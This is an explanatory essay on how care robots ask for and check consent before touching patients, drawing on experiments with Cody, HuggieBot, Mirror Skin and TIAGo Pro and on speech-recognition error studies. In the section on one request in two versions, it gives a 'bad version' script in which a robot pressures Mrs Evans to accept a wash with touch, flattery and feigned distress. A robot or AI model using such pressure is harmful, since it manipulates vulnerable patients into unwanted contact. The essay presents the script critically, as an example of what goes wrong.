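The robot should end with the question when it asks for consent. If it asks "Shall I wash your left arm?" and then remarks that it's a lovely morning, the person's "yes" could be agreement about the weather.

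### The robot that spoke first

One experiment seems to suggest that it is better for a robot to touch people without speaking first. Chen and colleagues had 56 people lie on a bed in a mock hospital room. Cody, a human-sized robot with two arms and a flat, towel-covered paddle for a hand, moved the paddle over each person's right forearm and lowered it until it sensed contact. It then wiped about 14 centimetres along the arm and back, and withdrew. The reach, the wipe and the withdrawal took about seven seconds each. The average force was 2.4 newtons, roughly the weight of a pack of butter.

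The participants were aged 18 to 29, and most studied engineering. They knew they would meet a robot, and the researchers had mentioned undesirable contact as a risk, but nobody had told them the robot would touch them on purpose.

The experiment had a two-by-two design with 14 people in each group. Cody made the same movement every time, but it gave half the participants the impression that it was cleaning them and the other half that it was comforting them. In each half, it spoke to some people before the touch and to the others afterwards. When Cody spoke before cleaning, it said, "I am going to rub your arm. I am going to clean you." The comfort line was "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." In both versions, Cody ended by saying that the doctor would be there shortly.

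The purpose of the touch made a large difference to how people felt about it. Ten of the 28 people in the comfort groups agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning groups. On a seven-point scale, people rated the necessity of the touch 4.8 if they thought it was for cleaning and 2.9 if they thought it was for comfort. Nobody's arm needed washing, so the difference came from what people believed. This is a good reason for a robot to state the purpose and check that the person has understood it. The researchers excluded six of their 63 recruits from the analysis for misunderstanding what the robot said or why it was touching them. The recruits were healthy students and the robot spoke only two short sentences, so a tired patient with poor hearing could certainly misunderstand too.

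Chen and colleagues expected a spoken warning before touch to help, but the results for nine of their 11 chosen measures were in the opposite direction. People who heard the robot speak first reported more arousal (feeling agitated or keyed up), a less positive mood and a stronger wish that the robot had not touched them. Only the arousal result passed the stricter threshold that the researchers set to allow for testing so many measures, so the other two are weaker evidence.

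Chen and colleagues suspect the voice startled people. The robot had stood silent for two minutes before it spoke, and one participant described its voice as "thundering". Of the 21 people who wanted a different voice, 13 were in the groups that heard it first. The researchers also think people who heard nothing still had a warning, because they could see the arm coming.

Measurements of skin conductance, which rises as people sweat slightly under stress, fit this explanation. The researchers had usable recordings from 40 people and scaled each person's readings from 0 to 1. When the robot spoke first, the speech raised the reading by an average of 0.26. When it moved first, the reach raised the reading by 0.33, which was not significantly different. A reach that followed speech added only 0.05. The wipe itself raised the reading in all four groups, so neither kind of warning prevented a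 response to the touch.

Chen and colleagues suggest two other possible explanations but don't settle the question. Hearing a robot state its intentions may make people apprehensive, or it may make the robot seem more like a person.

### A warning is not a question

Cody never asked the participants anything, so this experiment does not show that robots should not ask. The robot announced what it was about to do or, in the comfort groups, only said something soothing, and its arm started moving as soon as it finished speaking. Participants had no time to answer and no instructions for saying no, although an experimenter was ready to stop the robot if something went wrong.

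The comfort line also complicates the comparison, because it doesn't mention touch. Before the touch, half of the people counted as warned had heard only that everything would be all right. The experiment therefore compared speaking before a touch with speaking after it, which is not quite the same as comparing announced and unannounced touches.

The stronger wish not to be touched can be a reason for robots to ask first, although a sceptic could cite it against asking. If hearing about a touch in advance makes more people want to avoid it, those people would have said no if asked. A robot that kept quiet would get a better rating, but it would touch some people who would have refused. If the wish came only from the harsh voice, the remedy is a better voice. The participants' own suggestions also favour telling people first. Fifteen people said they would have liked some kind of warning,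 and 11 of them were among the 28 who had not had one.

Later evidence is also more favourable to speaking first. *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021) describes an experiment in a similar hospital setting with Pepper, a humanoid that has a face and looks friendlier than Cody. People felt safer and more comfortable, and liked the robot more, when it announced the touch.

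The useful lessons from Cody are about how a robot should ask. It should greet the person before making a request, so that the request isn't the first thing she hears in a quiet room. It should speak at a volume that suits the room and reach slowly where she can see it. But a visible reach can serve as a request for consent only if the person is free to respond. Cody's participants were told to keep their arm between the strips of tape and their face towards a camera. One said that being told not to move had made her worry about doing something wrong.

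### Speech, displays and offers

Of the common methods, only speech can easily cover all four parts of a request. It also reaches a patient lying on her side with her back to the robot. However, people mishear, wards are noisy, and visitors can listen in. Words can also be vague about places on the body, since "your shoulder" may or may not include the collarbone.

A display can show more exactly what touch is planned. *Mirror Skin* (Wagmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes covering a robot in a screen-like skin. If the robot is going to touch someone's left forearm with its right hand, a live picture of that forearm appears on the robot's hand, with an outline around it. The picture moves with the person, like a reflection. A small portrait shows who should do the touching. The robot's face means that the robot will reach for the person, while the person's face invites them to touch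 the robot.

The skin exists only in virtual reality so far. Wagmann and colleagues refined the design with seven robotics and design experts, then tested it on 12 adults aged 22 to 31. Participants wore headsets and had to work out, as fast as they could, who would touch whom and where. The possible targets were the palm, forearm and upper arm on each side. Each person did this 72 times, 24 times with each of three robots: one that only pointed and looked, a motionless one using the mirror, and a moving one using the mirror.

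| What the robot used | Correct answers | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures and gaze | 82% | 5.1 seconds |
| Mirror, before moving | 97% | 2.3 seconds |
| Mirror, while moving | 94% | 2.9 seconds |

Gestures did worst when the robot was about to touch the person, because people couldn't tell whether its hand was heading for the forearm or the upper arm. A washing robot has to make that distinction clear. The mirror was less pleasant, though. One participant said it made the robot seem less like a coworker and more like a machine giving instructions, and two of the 12 preferred plain gestures. Some people also found the picture hard to follow while the arm was moving, because the robot's body blocked the view or the curved surface distorted it.

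The study leaves several gaps on consent. Wagmann and colleagues argue that speech is prone to ambiguity, but they compared the mirror only with gestures and gaze. The robot always stopped before contact, and the participants were young, had normal or corrected vision and had practised beforehand. The picture also shows where the robot will touch but not why, and it gives the person no way to answer. Wagmann and colleagues suggest that a future version could show that the robot accepts or rejects a human's touch, but a care robot needs to let the person reject the robot's touch. The mirror also raises a privacy problem, because it needs a camera pointed at the patient and during a bath would show parts of her body on a screen that anyone in the room could see. A plain line drawing of a body with one region shaded would be better for intimate care, even though the experts found static symbols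 less engaging.

In the remaining method, the robot offers contact by moving into position and stopping, and the touch happens only if the person closes the gap. Hugging robots provide the clearest examples, including one of how to do it wrong.

Block, Christen and colleagues (2021), in *The Six Hug Commandments*, tested HuggieBot 2.0, a padded, heated robot about as tall as an adult, with 32 volunteers. In half of the hugs, the robot's camera detected the person walking towards it, and the hug began once they came within about two and a half metres. The robot then said "Can I have a hug, please?" but closed its arms without waiting for a reply, so the person's approach served as their answer. Block and colleagues thought this might have confused people and may partly explain why hugs started by walking scored no better than hugs started with a button. The arms were also slow, so many people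 stood awkwardly in front of the robot until it caught up. Nobody refused a hug, but the advertisements said the study was about hugging, so people who disliked the idea probably stayed away.

Block and colleagues' HuggieBot 3.0 lifts its arms and asks for a hug, then holds that pose for as long as the person needs. It closes its arms only when the person starts to walk towards it. The researchers made this a design rule so that hugs would be consensual and well timed. After watching a short video of how it worked, 16 new volunteers rated the start of the hug 6.9 out of 10 for naturalness on average. A three-step alternative had scored 4.6 with 12 pilot participants, who found it harder to learn.

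A person who walks into a robot's hug may not have agreed to everything the robot does during it, and she can't see where its hands will land on her back. HuggieBot 2.0 always hugged at the same height, and some people complained that it touched them in inappropriate places. HuggieBot 3.0 estimates the person's height first, and its hand placement scored 8.4 out of 10 for appropriateness, although one tall man who didn't stand up straight got a lower hug than he wanted and gave it a 4. The robot asks only about a hug, but it also rubs, pats and squeezes people during it. Most of the volunteers enjoyed this.

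Offering contact can also work when a robot gives practical help. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, 24 people aged 68 to 88 walked along a hospital corridor in Heidelberg with TIAGo Pro, a wheeled robot with two arms. An experimenter steered it from behind. Each person walked in four ways: without contact, holding the robot's wrist, with linked arms, and with a forearm resting on the robot's. For each kind of contact, the robot held out its arm, said something like "Please put your arm on mine", and waited for the person to do so before setting off.

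People generally liked this. Resting a forearm on the robot scored 8.9 out of 10, walking without contact 8.6, holding the wrist 8.5 and linking arms 7.4. Their behavior was consistent with the low score for linking arms. Several found the posture uncomfortable and didn't know where to put their arm, and they often only pretended to make contact. The typical force on the robot was 5.9 newtons with linked arms, compared with 14.3 when people rested a forearm on it. An advantage of offering contact is that a person who is unsure can touch the robot only lightly, and the robot can measure this.

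But these 24 people had agreed to a study in which everyone tried every kind of contact, so they were not choosing whether to touch the robot. "Please put your arm on mine" is an instruction, and none of the robot's lines mentioned the option of walking without contact. The Heidelberg researchers describe an earlier study by Piezzo and Suzuki that did offer a choice. Four older people in a nursing home could walk with Pepper without touching it, with a hand on its shoulder, or behind it with both hands on its shoulders. Only one chose contact. Four people are too few to estimate how many would refuse, and Pepper is only 1.2 metres tall, which may have made it awkward to hold. Still, the difference between one in four and 24 out of 24 illustrates how little taking part in an assigned condition tells us about what people would choose.

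None of the robots in these experiments told people how to refuse, as the next table shows.

| Robot | Action | Part of the person's body | Purpose | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cody, cleaning line | Rub | Arm, but not which one | Cleaning | Not mentioned |
| Cody, comfort line | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Reassurance | Not mentioned |
| Mirror Skin | Touch of some kind | Shown exactly | Not shown | Not shown |
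| HuggieBot 3.0 | Hug | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but staying put is enough |
| TIAGo Pro | Hold, link or rest | Hand or arm | Walking together, mentioned after contact | Not mentioned |

For a bed bath, the robot should ask aloud, with a simple picture for anyone who has trouble hearing or would rather not have the robot name the body part aloud. If the person can move, it also helps to offer the cloth by holding it a hand's breadth above the bed and letting them bring their arm to it. This doesn't work for washing the back, or for someone who is paralysed.

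### When to ask and how long to wait

The best time to ask is just before the robot starts. If it asks too early, the patient may have forgotten the question or changed her mind by the time the robot touches her. If it asks with its arm already over her, she has to stop the robot rather than let it start, which is harder. The robot should ask with its arms down and out of reach, from a place where she can see it without turning her head. Chen and colleagues point out that a patient lying in bed looks up at the machine, while people in a Japanese experiment with a more favorable result sat looking down at a small robot on a table. Designers can't do much about the bed, but they can lower the robot or move it back.

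The robot also has to ask before any preparation that the person would mind. For example, it should ask to wash someone's chest before folding down the blanket. It should wait if the person is talking to someone, half asleep or clearly in pain, unless the contact is urgent.

After asking, the robot should stop talking and keep still. Cody's remark about the doctor filled the only gap in which a participant could have objected. It is uncertain how long the silence needs to be, but the *Mirror Skin* experiment gives a rough idea of the minimum. Alert young adults, working as fast as they could, took 2.3 seconds with the clearest display and 5.1 seconds with only gestures to understand what the robot was going to do, and they didn't have to decide whether they wanted it. Two seconds is therefore too little time for almost everybody to reply. For an older patient, ten seconds would be a more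 sensible starting point, and staff should be able to lengthen it for someone who speaks slowly or needs time to operate a switch.

What the robot does when no answer comes matters more than exactly how long it waits. If it goes ahead after ten seconds of silence, the patient has to object within that time to avoid being touched. When the time runs out, the robot should only repeat the question, call a carer or move to another task. HuggieBot 3.0 has no time limit. It waits with its arms open, and if the person never comes, it doesn't hug them. A washing robot can't wait beside a wet patient indefinitely, but if she doesn't answer, it can cover her up and leave that part of the wash undone.

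She may also reply with a question, such as whether the water is warm or whether it will hurt. The robot should answer and then ask for permission again, because a question is not a yes. Deciding whether an unclear reply means yes is a separate, later problem.

### Pressure to say yes

Even a well-worded request from a robot can be hard to refuse, and touch is one source of pressure. Psychologists have known for decades that a light touch makes people more generous and obliging. Waitresses who briefly touch customers get bigger tips, and people are more willing to sign a petition if the person asking touches them. Hoffmann and Krämer tested whether robots have a similar effect by having 48 students talk to a Nao robot in a counselling conversation. The robot touched some of the students on the hand, for no practical reason. These students complied significantly more often with a request from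 the robot and reported better feelings. They mostly reacted to the touch by smiling and laughing.

The students the robot had touched did not rate it or the conversation any differently from those it hadn't, so a care home that relied on satisfaction surveys would probably miss the effect. Chen and colleagues mention a similar result from Nakagawa and colleagues, whose participants worked longer at a dull task when a robot touched and wiped their hands.

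Neither experiment tested whether touching someone makes them more likely to agree to further touching, and students may be easier or harder to sway than patients. A robot should still not pat or stroke a person, or rest a hand on her, while it asks for permission, because the precaution takes very little effort. In a bath, this means lifting the cloth off her forearm and letting go of her wrist before asking about her shoulders. If letting go would drop a limb or let her roll, the robot should finish the movement and put her down safely before asking anything new.

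Politeness is another source of pressure. Hoffmann and Krämer cite research in which people answered politely when a computer asked about its own performance, although they would deny being polite to a machine. "Can I have a hug, please?" draws on this politeness by presenting the hug as a favour to the robot, which feels unkind to refuse. This is harmless, even charming, with volunteers in a hugging study. But if a care robot said "May I wash you, please? I'd love to help", refusing would feel to the patient like disappointing the robot.

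People also go along with touches they would rather not have, so allowing a touch, even twice, is poor evidence of wanting it. After the first round of Chen and colleagues' experiment, 11 participants said they would have preferred the robot not to touch them. The researchers then asked everyone to lie down again for a second round, and all 56 allowed the touch. It was mild, and the 11 may have decided that it didn't matter or that leaving would be rude.

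#### Asking again

Repeating a question can be considerate, but it can also wear a person down. If the person didn't hear, the robot should ask again, preferably in fewer words. If they said no and something relevant has since changed, such as the water now being warm, it is fair for the robot to tell them so and ask once more. Otherwise, asking again straight after a refusal suggests that they gave the wrong answer, and asking a third time makes it obvious that the questions will stop only when they say yes.

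Robots make the problem of repeated asking worse because they don't get tired or embarrassed. A nurse who has heard "no" twice will usually feel awkward about asking a third time, but a robot will keep asking unless someone has set a limit. A reasonable limit is that after a clear no, the robot doesn't ask about that contact again during the session unless the person brings it up herself. The robot then tells a carer, who can find out whether she was cold, in pain or not in the mood. The limit should also cover rewordings, so that asking about her "arm", then her "elbow" and then "just a quick wipe" counts as three requests.

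Good carers often succeed in coaxing a reluctant patient to wash, and they notice when coaxing turns into bullying. No robot has shown that it can notice this. Until one does, coaxing is better left to people who know the patient, even though some patients who would have agreed with a little more effort from the robot may stay dirty.

#### Depending on the robot

People can easily refuse a hug from a robot in a laboratory, but someone who needs a wash will find it much harder to refuse the only helper who will come before lunch. She may also worry that refusing one thing will mean losing another, for example that a robot she sends away at nine won't come back with her breakfast.

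The remedy depends mostly on staffing. A person can refuse freely only if they can get washed another way within a reasonable time, and the robot can mention that alternative only if it exists. If the next carer comes at eleven, the robot should say so, because saying "soon" would be a small deception that helps it get consent. A care home should also keep refusals separate from the robot's other tasks, so that refusing a wash doesn't affect meals, medicine or how quickly anyone answers the call bell.

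This will become harder as care homes use robots to cover staff shortages. The Heidelberg researchers cite a forecast that Germany will be short of 352,000 carers by 2034. A home that buys a washing robot because it can't find enough staff will be tempted to stop offering washes by a person. If it does, asking still has some value, because a resident can choose the time and leave out the parts she minds most. But it would be dishonest to call her agreement to the wash itself a free choice.

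#### Whether information is enough

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that people may still feel pressured by a robot despite the usual reassurances that it is a machine, that it has no feelings and that they can always say no. Social robots smile, make eye contact and hesitate in ways that trigger the reactions people have to other people. Some of these reactions appear in infancy, and knowing that a machine is causing them doesn't stop them, just as filmgoers cry over characters they know are invented. A person could therefore understand everything about the robot and still be unable to make a meaningful decision.

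They support this with some odd experiments. People have poured orange juice over a plant when a robot told them to, and have followed a robot the wrong way in a simulated evacuation. People helped one robot for nearly 30% longer when its script fitted their cultural background, and another robot persuaded people to reveal intimate information by first telling them its own "secrets". People also tend to comply more with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen.

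Nobody thinks a patient's consent is void because she likes her nurse, but Berzuk and colleagues argue that her relationship with a robot is different. People influence each other and are vulnerable to each other, while a robot can influence a person's feelings but has none of its own for her to influence. It may also adjust its approach using data that she doesn't know it has.

It is harder to say how far this argument applies. Pouring juice on a plant has no consequences for a participant, so it doesn't show that a patient can't refuse to let a robot wash her. Three of Piezzo and Suzuki's four walkers turned down contact with a humanoid when they had a real alternative. The argument is most persuasive as a claim about design. Berzuk and colleagues themselves say that the risks depend largely on how people design a robot and where they use it. If the robot's smile and sympathetic voice undermine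 the choice, the designer can leave them out of the request, even if the robot is friendly the rest of the time. The robot can keep a neutral face while it asks, and it shouldn't look sad when the patient says no.

The choices a robot offers also matter. Berzuk and colleagues describe a robot that can hand someone an object but can't take it back, leaving the person stuck with it. A bedside screen with only "Yes" and "Ask me later" buttons would similarly give people no way to refuse. It needs a "No" button of the same size, and one press should be enough.

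### One request in two versions

Suppose the robot has washed Mrs Evans's arms at her first bath, and her neck and shoulders are next. She can hear and speak, and a carer called Ana is free at eleven.

In a bad version, the robot keeps one hand on her forearm and starts to raise the other towards her neck. It says in a bright voice, "You're doing so well! I'm just going to freshen up the rest of you now, okay? You want to look nice for your daughter, don't you?" It waits two seconds. When she says, "Oh, I don't know", it tilts its head and says, "Please? It'll only take a minute, and I'd hate to leave you like this."

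Nearly every phrase in the robot's request is a problem. "The rest of you" could mean any part of her body, and "freshen up" could mean anything from a damp cloth to a full wash. The robot says "okay?" only at the end of an announcement, while its arm is already moving. If she says yes to the question about her daughter, she hasn't agreed to be touched. The hand on her forearm may make her more compliant, and the robot's supposed distress makes refusing feel unkind. She doesn't know what will happen if she says no. A designer could still write this script with good intentions, because it sounds warm.

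In a better version, the robot lifts the cloth away, lets go of her arm and moves back to where she can see it, with its arms down. Then it says: "Mrs Evans, your arms are done. Your neck and shoulders are next. I would wash them with a warm cloth, stopping at your collarbones, and then dry them. You can say no. You can also do it yourself, or Ana can do it at eleven. Shall I wash your neck and shoulders?"

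Then it waits without moving. If she says yes, it brings the cloth up slowly from the side where she can see it and pauses just short of her skin. If she says no, it says "All right, I'll leave them" and asks whether she would like to take the cloth or wait for Ana. If she says "Oh, I don't know", it tells her there is no hurry and offers to come back to it after her legs. If she doesn't answer, it asks once more in one short sentence, and if she still doesn't answer, it leaves her neck and shoulders alone.

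The better version takes about 25 seconds to say at an unhurried pace, so ten requests that long would add over four minutes to a bath. Most can be shorter. Once Mrs Evans knows that she can say no and that Ana is coming at eleven, the robot can ask, "Shall I wash and dry your lower legs, from the knees down?" It should return to the full version for anything intimate, painful or new to her, and whenever Ana's plans change.

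## Checking that the answer was yes

After the robot asks Mrs Evans whether it may wash her neck and shoulders, its sensors pick up a sound, a movement or nothing. Before it touches her, it needs good reason to think that she was the one who answered, that she was answering this question, and that she meant yes.

### Five kinds of answer

Sarathy and colleagues sort the signals people give into five kinds of cue. Their example of a withholding cue is a restaurant guest who holds a palm over a wine glass and says "not yet". The guest hasn't refused, so the waiter should come back later. A guest who will accept a refill only if it is a particular Malbec gives a conditional cue. The table applies all five to the bath.

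| Cue | What Mrs Evans might say | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Granting | "Yes, go ahead" | Start slowly, and do only what it asked about |
| Denying | "No, not my neck" | Leave that part, tell a carer, and not ask again this session unless she brings it up |
| Withholding | "Not yet" | Stay back, and ask when she would like it to come back |
| Revoking | "Actually, leave it", after saying yes | Cancel the permission at once, and stop if it has started |
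| Conditional | "Only if the water's warm" | Check, tell her the result, and start only if the condition holds |

"No" is a denying cue if the person hasn't agreed to anything and a revoking cue if she has, so the robot must keep track of what it has permission to do. If she says no to something she gave standing consent for, the robot should cancel it for that day, and staff can ask her later whether she meant to withdraw her consent permanently.

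Conditions can also continue to apply after the wash starts. "Only if Ana's here" means that the robot has to stop when Ana leaves the room. If the robot can't check a condition, it should treat the answer as a no until a carer can check it.

A cue also refers to a particular action. Sarathy and colleagues describe a head waiter who steps close to a guest and says "May I?" The guest holds out his arms and the waiter takes his coat. Neither of them mentioned the coat, but custom made it clear that the guest was agreeing to hand it over and not to a pat-down, which would have been outrageous. There is no such custom yet for a robot at a bedside, so a one-word answer has a clear scope only if the question named the action and the body part.

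### Jokes, hints and other people's answers

Suppose a robot offers to wash a woman's neck and shoulders, and she replies, "Only if you buy me dinner first." The reply is phrased as a condition, but a modern language model will usually recognise it as a joke. That doesn't settle whether she wants the wash, because people joke when they are happy to go along with something and also when they are embarrassed. The robot should treat the joke as if she hadn't answered and say, "I'm not sure if that was a yes. Shall I wash your neck and shoulders, or leave them?"

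Robots should take similar care with indirect answers. "My neck's been itching all night" probably means yes, while "My daughter's coming at ten" could mean "be quick" or "not now". Sarathy and colleagues leave open whether a robot should confirm an unclear cue or accept apparent consent, but it should confirm before touching someone.

Sometimes someone else answers for the person being asked. In two care homes, researchers observed staff answering for residents who had trouble communicating after a stroke (*The provision of person‐centred care for care home residents with stroke*, 2022). One nurse said, "We're asking and we're answering now ourselves for them." If Mrs Evans's daughter says "Yes, Mum loves a wash", the robot has learned something about Mrs Evans but doesn't have her consent. It should turn back to Mrs Evans and ask her by name.

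To check that the person said yes, the robot's software has to know who spoke. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* found that transcription software made errors about whose turn it was in 7.3% of turns and credited 2.2% of words to the wrong speaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) notes that a transcript can record a clinician's question as the patient's statement. A robot can check which direction the sound came from and whether the person's lips moved, although a relative leaning over the person may still confuse it.

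Relaying a person's answer is different from answering for them. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, has speech that strangers find hard to understand, and his colleague Fernando Lobo often repeats what he has said. A robot can accept a relayed answer if the person has chosen the interpreter, answers first and can correct the interpreter.

The hardest case is a "yes" from someone who has turned away from the robot and pulled up the blanket. The robot should stay back and say, "We can leave it if you'd rather." If she again agrees to be touched and turns towards the robot, it can begin. If she agrees but stays turned away, a carer should speak to her.

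Body language should be able to stop a touch, but only a clear gesture made in answer to the robot's question should authorise one. Wrongly reading a yes is much worse than wrongly reading a no, which only leads to one more question. There seems to be no benchmark of how often a robot about to touch someone mistakes reluctance for willingness, and general accuracy at recognising gestures, discomfort or pain wouldn't supply that figure. Parkinson's disease can make a face look blank, cerebral palsy can cause grimaces that mean nothing, and someone who is deaf in one ear may turn away to hear better. Staff therefore need to tell the robot what is normal for each person.

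People also misread body language. A manager in the stroke study took a resident's thumbs-up and smile to mean that he knew exactly what staff were talking about. In *Modifications to consent documentation with adults with communication disorders following brain injury*, many participants said they had understood the information but could not explain it in their own words. So a person can give a clear yes without having understood the question, which may also raise doubt about their capacity to consent.

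### How silence becomes "okay"

A robot designed never to treat silence as consent may still do so, because speech recognisers sometimes transcribe words that nobody said. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, on 301,317 recordings that contained no speech. It produced text for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and 0.94% were "okay", which is roughly 1,100 false okays, or about one for every 260 recordings.

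Part of Whisper works like a language model, so when the audio contains little information, it tends to produce a likely phrase. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of an empty room. Retraining reduced this to 2.4%, or one clip. But the retrained version still produced words 47.8% of the time on real recordings without voices.

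Barański and colleagues tested two remedies for the words Whisper invents. The first is a voice detector, which passes on only the parts of a recording that seem to contain speech. When they added noise before or after real speech, a good detector cut the word error rate from 105% to 8%. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.) The second remedy deletes phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thanks for watching". The list of phrases leaves out common expressions, including "okay", because people really say them. A care robot can't rely on this filter to catch a false yes, so it needs the voice detector as well as evidence that the voice belonged to the person it is about to touch.

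Making a speech recogniser less likely to invent words can also make it miss real speech. One version that Zolkepli tested invented far fewer words but recovered only 41.1% of the phrases people had spoken, compared with 69.8% for the original. The robot asks again if the recogniser misses a whole answer, but missing only the "don't" in "don't wash me" results in a false acceptance.

### How well machines recognise speech

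Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The character error rate does the same for letters.

Dysarthria is slurred or weak speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, retrained a public recogniser on about 950 hours of impaired speech and tested it on 124 new speakers. They grouped the speakers by how poorly another recogniser had transcribed their speech. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, tuned Whisper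 to Condado's voice alone.

Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it hard to find or understand words. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites Kollapally and Akers's 2025 comparison of four recognisers. Zolkepli compared clear recordings of people reading aloud to speech mixed with background noise.

| Speech | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
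| Mild dysarthria, leading commercial services | About 1–2% of words | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Severe dysarthria, all eight services | Over 51% of words | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Easiest group of impaired speakers, after retraining | 1.9% of characters | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Hardest group of impaired speakers, after retraining | 30.6% of characters, down from 51.9% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| One man with cerebral palsy, tuned to his voice | 12% of words, down from 30% | Condado and Lobo |
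| Aphasia, best of four recognisers | About 21% of words (median) | *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* |
| Clear reading aloud, Whisper | 3.5% of words | Zolkepli |
| Speech in noise, Whisper | 34.5% of words | Zolkepli |

Some of the commercial services now have newer versions, but the results from November 2026 show that severe impairment is still a serious problem. A bathroom may also be harder than the benchmarks, because Alsayegh and Masood used recordings from head-worn microphones, while a robot may have to listen from the end of the bed with a tap running.

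There is less evidence about old age itself. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports a best word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for standard software. About three quarters of the test speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, who are mostly older, so the error rates reflect the disease as well as age.

Human listeners struggle too. In a small test with recordings of three patients, *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* (2026) found Whisper about as accurate as eight untrained listeners. In a 2026 *Case Report*, a recogniser tailored to one patient with severe aphasia and dysarthria identified 72.65% of the patient's words, while 12 rehabilitation professionals averaged 56.75%. Familiarity makes a large difference. Lobo couldn't understand Condado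 when they met more than 25 years ago, but now understands him almost perfectly. When a robot calls for help with an unclear answer, it should call someone who knows the person.

None of these figures is a false acceptance rate. If a recogniser turns "please don't wash my arm" into "please wash my arm", it gets only one word in five wrong but reverses the meaning. Zheng and colleagues give a milder example. For "how do you spell exercise", the output "how do you feel exercise" has half as many word errors as "how to spell exercise" but loses much more of the meaning.

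A robot asking for consent has the advantage of needing to recognise only a few answers. Nguyen and colleagues found a character error rate of 0.75% on sentences that the same speaker had recorded for training, compared with 5.02% when a known speaker said something new. This suggests that staff should record each resident saying "yes", "no", "wait" and "stop" before the first bath. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the test and training recordings came from the same sessions, and people sound different when they are tired.

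The robot should also ask for a real word instead of accepting "mm-hm". In *“Mm-hm,” “Uh-uh”*, Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023) tested two medical speech recognisers on 76 such sounds that carried clinical information, mostly answers to a doctor's questions. One recogniser got 94.7% wrong and the other 98.7%. They usually lost the meaning. They never swapped a yes for a no, which is reassuring, but only six of the 76 sounds were "uh-uh". The tests date from late 2021, so current software may do better.

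Even perfect recognition wouldn't solve the problem, because "mm-hm" often means only "I'm listening". *Virtual vs. standardized patients* (2026) describes a simulated patient that medical students questioned aloud. Its speech system's most common type of error, 37.1% of the total, was treating sounds such as "ok" as new questions when the students were only acknowledging an answer. A washing robot should therefore ignore any "okay" said before it has finished asking.

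### Answering without speech

Some people with aphasia know what they want to say but say "yes" when they mean "no", so even perfect speech recognition can give the robot the wrong answer. *Using Yes or No Questions*, an advice page on aphasia, suggests adding a gesture or picture to the word. The Aphasia Institute's *Tips for Communicating with a Person with Aphasia* (2011) recommends a written YES and NO and asking one thing at a time. If the person says "yes" while pointing to NO, the robot doesn't have consent.

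Staff can check how reliable someone's answers are before the robot relies on them. A French hospital developed a questionnaire of ten closed questions to do this. A trial listing, Veeva's *yes no questionnaire for aphasic patients ynq*, describes a study of 152 patients who are classed as reliable or unreliable respondents based on a speech therapist's assessment. Reliability can change, so *Early nursing interventions in post-stroke neurological rehabilitation* (2026) advises nurses to report changes and to have the whole team use one agreed method. The robot also needs to be updated with any change before it next washes the person.

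People who can't speak, or whose speech the robot can't recognise, have several other ways to answer:

- A switch gives a clear signal to anyone who can press it reliably. But a spasm can press it too, so the robot should count only a press that starts after the question ends, and "no" needs its own switch.
- Gaze works for people who can barely move. The difficulty is that people also look at a word in order to read it. The robot can ask for a longer look, then for a glance at a separate "confirm" box.
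- Head movements are quick, but tremor can look like a shake of the head, and a nod is difficult with the head on a pillow.
- An open mouth can invite a spoon. It is weak evidence by itself, because people also open their mouths to yawn, to talk and to say no.

Feeding robots have used many of these methods. Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019), in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, list commercial devices that people control with a button or joystick, and research systems that use gaze, touch sensors or brain signals. The commercial devices bring the food to a fixed point outside the mouth, and the person leans forward to take it. This is good for consent because nothing enters the person's mouth unless they move, but it excludes people who can't lean forward.

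Park and colleagues' robot puts the spoon inside the user's mouth. The user clicks buttons with a finger, head tracker or eye tracker. One button fills the spoon, another wipes off any excess and a third starts the feeding. After clicking the third, the user turns their head towards a camera on the robot's wrist, which locates their mouth. Nine people with motor impairments tried the system, including Henry Evans, who cannot speak or move his limbs and used it to feed himself at home.

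A feeding robot doesn't have to interpret a reply if the person starts each mouthful with a click. An accidental click is also less dangerous when she still has to turn her head to eat. A washing robot could work the same way, waiting until she presses a button such as "wash my left arm" or "wash my face". This would suit people who can use a screen and find the robot's questions tiresome, as long as the screen explains what each button does.

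### What a 2% error rate means over a year

Suppose a care-home robot makes 100 requests a day and residents refuse ten of them. The robot wrongly accepts 2% of refusals. The 2% is an assumption, chosen to show the arithmetic:

10 refusals a day × 365 days × 0.02 = 73 unconsented contacts a year

Staff might not notice when the robot touched someone who had refused, because it would touch people with consent more than 400 times as often. Overall accuracy would also be misleading, because a robot that took every answer as a yes would be right 90% of the time and would override all 3,650 refusals a year. Software that uses context to guess at unclear answers may tend to guess yes, since most people do say yes.

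Now add a second check, such as a switch press after a spoken yes. It wrongly passes 10% of refusals, which makes it much worse than the first check. If the two checks fail independently, the robot acts on a refusal only when both are wrong:

3,650 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 7.3 unconsented contacts a year

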